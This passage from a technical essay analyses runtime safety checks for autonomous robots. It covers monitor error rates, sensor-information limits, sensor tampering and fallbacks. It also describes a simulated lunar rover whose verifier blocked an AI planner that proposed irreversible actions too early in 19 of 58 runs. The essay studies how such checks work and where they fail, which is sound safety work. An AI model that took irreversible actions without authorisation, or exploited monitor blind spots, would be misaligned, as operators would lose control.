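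A designer is well placed to choose some of these numbers, because she knows how hard the robot brakes and how often its predictions fail. But she doesn't know who walks on a particular ward, and her company probably sells more robots if they move faster. The hospital knows its wards and can record how people move there, but it also suffers from every delay, which gives it a reason to prefer a narrow set. The best argument for involving a regulator is that patients and visitors bear most of the risk and nobody consults them.

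If a regulator fixed the width directly, inspection would be easy, because anyone can check whether a robot plans for people moving at up to 1.6 m/s. But 5% of people on one ward could exceed that speed, compared with 30% on a children's ward, so the same limit would protect them very unequally. It would make more sense for the regulator to set the highest acceptable risk, the hospital to supply the records, and the designer to supply the method for calculating a width from both. The regulator would also have to say whether the risk limit applies to people on average or to each group separately, since this determines whether the children are protected.

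The conformal floor limits how strict such a rule can be. If the regulator allowed one person in 100,000 to exceed the assumed speed, a hospital with 40 encounters a day would need almost seven years of records. A hundred such hospitals could pool enough records in 25 days, but they would have to assume that people move the same way on all their wards.

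## Whether sensor data and a fallback can carry the verdict

Suppose the robot has reached Room 15 and its software reports "open". Bensalem and colleagues would say that a verdict is now possible, but the monitor relies on an estimate, which can be wrong. Their proof about verdicts before departure uses two afternoons that the certifier can't tell apart. The same problem can arise after the robot arrives, because two different afternoons can produce the same camera image.

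If a parked bed hides the closure notice, the sensor data $\xi$ are identical whether the room is open or closed, so any rule that computes a verdict from $\xi$ is wrong on one of the two afternoons. The earlier lower limit on the chance of a wrong verdict still applies, with $\xi$ in place of the information before departure. A good sensor makes this limit small on most runs, but the limit stays above zero wherever readings are noisy or something blocks the view.

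### What a monitor's errors do to its verdicts

In the earlier illustration, 100 of 1,000 runs are outside the ODD. Suppose the monitor misses 10% of those and wrongly refuses 5% of the others.

| | Outside the ODD | Inside the ODD | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Refused | 90 | 45 | 135 |

About 1.2% of the permitted runs are still outside the ODD. The monitor refuses 13.5% of all runs, and a third of those refusals are needless. The monitor still does far better than anything the certifier could do from her desk. Refusing every morning run also led to 10 unsafe permissions, but it caused 410 needless refusals, compared with 45 for the monitor. If one unsafe permission is as bad as 20 needless refusals, the monitor reduces the weighted total from 610 to 245.

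The 1.2% isn't a property of the monitor alone. If $\alpha$ is the share of runs outside the ODD, $m$ the share of those that the monitor misses and $f$ the share of good runs it refuses, then

$$P(\text{outside} \mid \text{permitted}) = \frac{\alpha m}{\alpha m + (1-\alpha)(1-f)}$$

If building work put 30% of runs outside the ODD, 4.3% of the runs the same monitor permits would be outside it. So the hospital needs to know how often conditions fall outside the ODD before it can tell how far to trust a "yes". The runtime check was supposed to replace that kind of assumption.

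The miss rate $m$ doesn't depend on $\alpha$, but a tester has to measure it. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses at most 1% of bad runs, she needs about 300 bad runs without a miss. With 40 trips a day and 10% of them outside the ODD, that takes about 75 days. She can go faster by staging closures, but then she measures the miss rate only for staged closures. The miss rate is also an average, so it can be low even if the monitor misses every closure announced by one nurse who hangs the notice where the camera can't see it.

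In the dangerous cases, which Or calls silent failures, the software authorises an action that is unsafe in the true state of the world, or for which the evidence was insufficient. Under the second condition, a robot that enters Room 15 without having seen the door has failed even if the room happens to be open.

In his example, a warehouse robot's planner proposes a shortcut when the robot's map is out of date or a pallet is blocking its view. A filter for harmful instructions passes the command because fetching a pallet is not malicious. The motion controller also passes it, without a crash or an alarm, because it treats the map as correct.

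Or's proposal is to authorise an action only if it satisfies every constraint in all the states that the evidence leaves open. His robot drives at 1.2 m/s and needs 0.95 m to stop, including the safety margin, but can rely on only 0.8 m of clear floor. The check should therefore refuse the command or change it. By his formula, slowing to about 1.04 m/s would be enough.

This is a worst-case bound, but it covers only the worlds that fit the data instead of all the worlds the robot might meet. The sensor data makes the bound less restrictive but doesn't remove the need for one. An engineer still has to decide how much error to allow around each reading, so the problem of width remains.

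### How long a reading stays good

Sensor data describe the world at the time of the reading, and someone may close off the room while software turns an image into an estimate and the estimate into a verdict. Every verdict therefore needs a bound on how much the world can change before the next reading.

For people in the corridor, the bound comes from their speed. At full speed, the robot needs a separation of 1.8 m if a person can walk at 1.6 m/s. If the measurement is half a second old, the person may be 0.8 m closer than measured, so the robot needs a measured separation of about 2.6 m. This assumes that the robot has subtracted the distance it has driven since the measurement.

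A closure has no top speed. Suppose, as an illustration, that staff close an open Room 15 once every eight hours on average, at times nobody can predict. If the register listed the room as open $\Delta$ minutes ago, the chance that staff have closed it since is

$$1 - e^{-\Delta/480}$$

| Age of the reading | Chance of a closure since |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.2% |
| 5 minutes | 1.0% |
| 30 minutes | 6.1% |
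| 2 hours | 22% |

A hospital can use sensor readings up to about five minutes old if it accepts a 1% risk from their age alone. If it insists on a worst-case bound, no reading is recent enough, because a closure could happen a second after it is taken.

Guaranteed advance notice of closures would solve this problem. If staff must record each closure ten minutes before the procedure starts, a reading of "open" is good for ten minutes. A robot that needs three minutes in the room must then enter within seven minutes of the reading. A lock that keeps the procedure from starting while the robot is inside would be more reliable than a rule for staff, who may skip the register in an emergency, but few hospitals would want to delay emergency care for a robot.

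In the architecture of Bensalem and colleagues, the operational layer gives a yes-or-no verdict and also sets such limits in an "autonomy envelope". The envelope specifies the level of autonomy, the permitted actions and tools, and the longest time the agent may act before the next checkpoint. In this example, that time would be ten minutes minus the age of the reading.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose a similar check in a research agenda, *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*. Before acting, the system would check whether its observations are recent enough, its model applies to the situation, its risk estimates have support and a backup is feasible. How recent the observations must be depends on the action and on how far ahead it commits the machine.

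### How much a sensor has to tell

Information theory gives a minimum for how much a sensor must reveal before any rule can act on it safely. Zhong and Zhu derive one in an appendix, using an older result called Fano's inequality. There are $q$ equally likely situations, and no action is safe in more than one of them. The sensor's output is $Y$, the true situation is $X$, and the system may choose an unsafe action with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$, which measures in bits how much the output reveals about the situation, must then satisfy

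$$I(X;Y) \ge \log_2 q - h_2(\varepsilon) - \varepsilon \log_2(q-1)$$

where $h_2(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Suppose the robot is in a corridor with four doors, and staff are about to wheel a bed out of one of them. The corridor has four parking bays, and each is clear of the bed for only one of the doors.

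| Accepted chance of choosing a wrong bay | Information needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 bits |
| 1% | 1.90 bits |
| 5% | 1.63 bits |
| 10% | 1.37 bits |
| 75% | 0 |

A robot with no information picks one of the four bays at random and is wrong 75% of the time. A sensor that names the right bay 99% of the time, and otherwise names each of the other three equally often, supplies 1.90 bits, so the bound is as tight as it can be for that sensor.

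The formula can also allow error rates much lower than the robot can achieve. A sensor that shows only which side of the corridor the bed will come from supplies one bit. Under the formula, one bit might allow an error rate as low as 19%, but the robot still has to guess between two doors and is wrong half the time. Zhong and Zhu make the same point more generally, that the amount of information doesn't determine which actions are safe together.

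The requirement no longer applies when the situations share a safe action. The robot outside Room 15 can always wait, so it can stay safe without any information, though it needs some to be useful. Zhong and Zhu count an action as unsafe if it lacks a guarantee, even if it would have turned out well. They also note that no sensor helps with an event that happens after the system has acted if nothing in the data predicted it. If staff choose the door only after the robot has parked, the robot needs a bay clear of all four doors.

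#### Limits that depend on the task

Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, ask how well any controller could do with a given sensor, however large its neural network or fast its computer. They score the robot with a reward between 0 and 1 for each decision. Let $R^{\perp}$ be the best average reward it can get without sensing. In one version of their result, the best average reward with the sensor is at most the largest $p$ for which

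$$p\log_2\frac{p}{R^{\perp}} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-R^{\perp}} \le I$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between the sensor's output and the state. With four doors, $R^{\perp}$ is 1/4, and the formula gives the same limits as the table.

Such a limit can show that a sensor is inadequate for a task, but a sensor that passes may still be inadequate. The monitor from the beginning of this section is an example. Always permitting gives the correct verdict on 90% of runs, so $R^{\perp} = 0.9$, and with that value the formula's upper limit on correct verdicts reaches 100% at 0.15 bits per run. The monitor supplies about 0.27 bits, but it is right on only 94.5% of runs, and no other rule based on its output does better.

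The limit also allows a fair comparison of two sensors. If a robot with one sensor does better in practice than the limit for the other, the first sensor is better for that task, whatever software is used with the second. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that such limits might help settle the dispute over whether self-driving cars can rely on cameras alone.

Some tasks need hardly any sensing. In a standard test problem, a robot starts at an unknown place in a short row of positions and must reach a goal without falling into lava. Moving left once and then right twice reaches the goal from every possible start. This fixed sequence has an average reward of 3.425 over five steps, and Majumdar and colleagues calculate that no controller with a useless sensor can average more than 3.5. The sequence serves the same purpose as a common safe action.

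Pacelli and Theodorou (2026), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle*, found a weakness in this method when a robot acts over many steps. The method calculates how much the sensor would reveal if the robot weren't using it to steer. Without that steering, the linen trolley would drift far from its line, and each reading would reveal a lot about its position. Good steering keeps the trolley close to the line, where a reading of the same precision reveals much less. The older limit therefore overestimates how much information the sensor provides, and the overestimate is largest where feedback works best.

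Their correction uses this circular dependence. A controller with a low average cost must keep the system within a narrow range, which limits how much information the sensor can provide and therefore how low the cost can go. They prove that the two conditions meet at exactly one cost and that no controller can achieve a lower average. A computer can find this cost by repeatedly halving an interval. In a simple problem with a known optimum, the new limit reached over 80% of the true minimum cost at moderate sensor noise. For a simulated car following a target, it gave a useful figure at every noise level, while a limit based on the uncontrolled car gave none.

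An engineer can use these results early, when choosing between a camera and a laser scanner. They don't help with the safety verdict on a particular occasion, because they concern averages and require a model of both the sensor and the task.

### When some of the sensors are corrupted

The calculations so far assume that errors are accidental. But someone could also tamper with a sensor, and could make it give the false readings that do the most harm.

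Redundant sensors help up to a point. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) and *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) both give the limit for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes. If half or more of the sensors are corrupted, nobody can reconstruct the system's state correctly. Suppose four sensors watch the door of Room 15, and two report "open" and two "closed". Either pair could be the corrupted one, so the readings fit both an open door and a closed one. Three sensors are enough if one gives false readings, and five are enough if two do.

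A majority of sound sensors isn't always enough to reconstruct the state. According to *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (2021), the state can be reconstructed despite $s$ corrupted sensors exactly when any $2s$ sensors can be removed and the rest still determine it. If the robot has five sensors but only three can detect a closure, it tolerates one corrupted sensor but not two. Checking the condition directly means trying every set of $2s$ sensors, and with 20 sensors, three of them corrupted, there are 38,760 sets of six.

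These results hold even when the errors of the corrupted sensors are coordinated, so they also cover some ordinary faults. Five identical cameras facing the same low sun may all fail in the same way, so they can offer less protection than two sensors of different kinds. Signed readings like those Chow and colleagues propose don't solve this problem either. A signature shows that a reading came from the camera, but the reading can still mislead if somebody has hung a notice on the wrong door.

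The robot at Room 15 needs fewer correct sensors because it doesn't have to reconstruct the state. It can be set to enter only if all the sensors that watch the door report "open". It then goes into a closed room only if every sensor is wrong, so with four sensors it tolerates three corrupted ones. But a single corrupted sensor can keep it out indefinitely. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the robot does when it can't go in.

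### What the robot does after a no

The monitor in the example refuses on 135 runs in 1,000, and safety then depends on the fallback. Bensalem and colleagues let the operational layer restrict the plan, hand control to a person or bring the agent to a "minimal risk condition", a term from automated driving for a stable, stopped state. The system can also compute a revised plan, which must also pass the checks.

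A fallback is also an action, so it has to be a common safe action. The robot between the two facing doors had no such action, so a refusal by the monitor wouldn't have helped it.

The data that trigger a fallback may also be too poor for choosing the right one. Suppose the robot feels a bump low down, where its scanner can't see, and its fallback after any contact is to clear the corridor by driving to the nearest bay. That is sensible if it has hit a bag of linen, but if it has knocked over a patient who is now lying against its wheels, driving on could injure them badly. Since the robot can't tell which has happened, it should stay where it is and call for help, if a blocked corridor is the lesser danger.

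Some machines have to move before they can wait safely. Ma and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot carrying a load over slippery ground, which may first have to shift its feet to avoid falling over. They also warn that a vehicle that keeps waiting can avoid every immediate conflict and still cause a deadlock, or lead other road users to behave less predictably.

Handing over to a person works only if a person is free. Say a hospital has 20 robots that each make 40 trips a day, spread over 12 hours. At the monitor's refusal rate, they call for help about nine times an hour. If one nurse answers every call and each takes four minutes, she is busy 36 minutes of every hour, which is heavy but possible. Then a power failure darkens every corridor, and all 20 robots leave their ODD in the same minute. The last one waits 76 minutes for her, perhaps in a doorway that staff need, even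 though every robot has followed its approved fallback. Assessors who approve robots one at a time would miss this problem, because they treat the refusals as independent when one event can cause all of them.

### A lunar rover that may stop and hold

In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) combine sensing and a fallback in a planner for maintenance robots on the Moon. They have tested it only in simulation. A large AI model proposes the steps of a repair or delivery, and a small program decides which of them the rover may carry out. The program doesn't assume that the model or the inventory records are correct. It marks each claim as true, false or undecided, and only measurements can change the mark.

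In one simulated mission, a power unit has failed and the only spare module is defective. The rover could take a module from a working unit that is still switched on, but this would permanently ruin the connector, so the rover needs permission from Earth. A reply takes about five minutes, and Earth will soon sink below the horizon.

The program treats actions differently according to whether the rover can undo them:

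- **Reversible actions**, such as looking for a part at its recorded place, may go ahead unless the program knows that one of their conditions is false. A wrong guess costs only time.
- **Irreversible actions**, such as removing that module, may go ahead only when the program knows that all their conditions are true. If any is undecided, the program works out the quickest set of measurements that would settle it.

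Huang and colleagues prove that, as long as the measurements are correct, the rover never takes an irreversible action when the condition for it is false, whatever the AI model proposes. The rover took no such action in 21,000 trials with correct measurements, or in 58 runs with a detailed physical simulation and a real AI model. In those 58 runs, the model proposed irreversible actions too early 19 times, and the program held back every one.

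A more permissive rule, which allowed any action whose conditions weren't known to be false, led to a hazardous action in about 7% of the trials. In most of these trials (1,405 of 2,033), nobody had ever checked the condition that turned out to be false. False inventory records accounted for only 12.

A third rule required proof before every action, reversible or not. It was just as safe, but the rover got stuck in 328 trials. In nearly all of these, it had not established whether its gripper was holding something, or what. It had to empty the gripper before it could read a label, but it wasn't allowed to put anything down until it had confirmed that the spot was free. The same could happen to a hospital robot that may not drive towards Room 15 until it has established whether the room is open.

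#### When the measurements are wrong

The proof assumes correct measurements, so Huang and colleagues also ran trials with errors added to the readings. With up to 2% of readings wrong, there were no hazardous actions in 5,000 trials. At 5% there were 2 in 1,000 trials, and at 10% there were 4. The rates stay low because a wrong reading does harm only when it determines whether a condition for an irreversible action is met. In the detailed simulation, 0.72% of readings were wrong, though the wrist camera was wrong 4.7% of the time about whether the gripper held anything.

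The trials drew each error independently, but a shadow that hides a label will usually still hide it at the second look, so real errors could be more dangerous than these figures suggest. Huang and colleagues list such repeated errors among their next steps. The 58 detailed runs alone would support only an upper limit of about 5% on the rate of hazardous runs, by the earlier formula for clean runs.

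The planner deals with sensor data going out of date partly by assumption. The rover reads the state of the equipment before every action, and the proof assumes that nothing outside the rover's control changes between the reading and the action. It also assumes that other facts, such as whether a storage place is free, change only when the rover changes them. This second assumption is reasonable at an uncrewed outpost, but it can fail on a hospital ward, where a nurse can put a tray on the free table while the robot is turning round.

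#### What a certified hold proves

If the program finds that the rover can't settle a condition in time, or if operators on Earth refuse permission, the rover stops in what Huang and colleagues call a certified hold. Unlike an ordinary stop, which shows only that the software has run out of instructions, this hold comes with a certificate that names the blocked action and proves that no method relying only on verified knowledge could carry it out during the rest of the mission.

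Four of the 58 runs ended this way. In three, Earth had refused the rover's request. In the fourth, the rover had to send its request within the first 616.5 seconds of the mission to get a reply before Earth set, but the AI model didn't propose sending it until 723.5 seconds. The rover went into its hold a tenth of a second later. Of the other runs, 48 succeeded, and most of the remaining six failed because the rover had dropped something it couldn't pick up.

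The certificate doesn't prove that waiting is harmless. Huang and colleagues didn't need it to, since a rover standing still at an empty outpost blocks no one. A robot that waits in a hospital corridor may block a bed, and a proof that it can't enter Room 15 doesn't rule that out. The hospital would need a second proof that the robot's stopping place is safe for as long as it may have to stay there.

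Reversible and irreversible actions are also harder to separate on a ward. The lunar program lets the rover act on a guess when the action is reversible, because a failed attempt leaves everything as it was. The hospital robot can always reverse its own movement by rolling back out of Room 15, but that doesn't undo the entry for a patient in the middle of a procedure. Someone has to classify entering a room as irreversible before the robot arrives, and probably driving near people too.
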